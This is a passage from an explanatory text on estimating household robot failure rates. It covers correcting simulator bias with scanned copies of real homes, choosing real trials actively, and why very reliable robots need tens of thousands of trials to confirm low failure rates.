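where $S_G$ is the simulated failure rate in generated homes and $S_H$ is the simulated failure rate in copies of homes from the population. If the simulator gives 5 percent in the generated homes but would give 8 percent in copies of customers' homes, the corrected estimate is 3 points too low, no matter how many real trials there are.

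Weighting the generated homes by stratum can bring $S_G$ closer to $S_H$, so the two corrections work together. The tester can also check what difference remains without sending a robot to anyone's house. To do this, the tester scans a random sample of homes, converts the scans into simulated copies, and compares failure rates in the copies with those in generated homes of the same stratum. Scanning a home is much quicker than running hours of trials in it, but the scans must include what is on the floor.

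Choosing real trials carefully saves some effort. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) compares ways of choosing up to 100 real trials to estimate performance on a fixed list of configurations, which vary in camera viewpoint, table height and object position. The same approach could direct home visits to the strata where the simulator is least reliable, but the result would represent customers' homes only if the list of configurations did.

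For very reliable robots, real trials are too few to correct much. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites a protocol from the Toyota Research Institute with 50 real rollouts per task, policy and condition. In the weighted example, with a failure rate of 0.00136, even 100 real trials would have only a 13 percent chance of including at least one failure. By the rule of three, showing with real trials alone that a robot fails less than once in 10,000 attempts would take about 30,000 consecutive trials without a failure.
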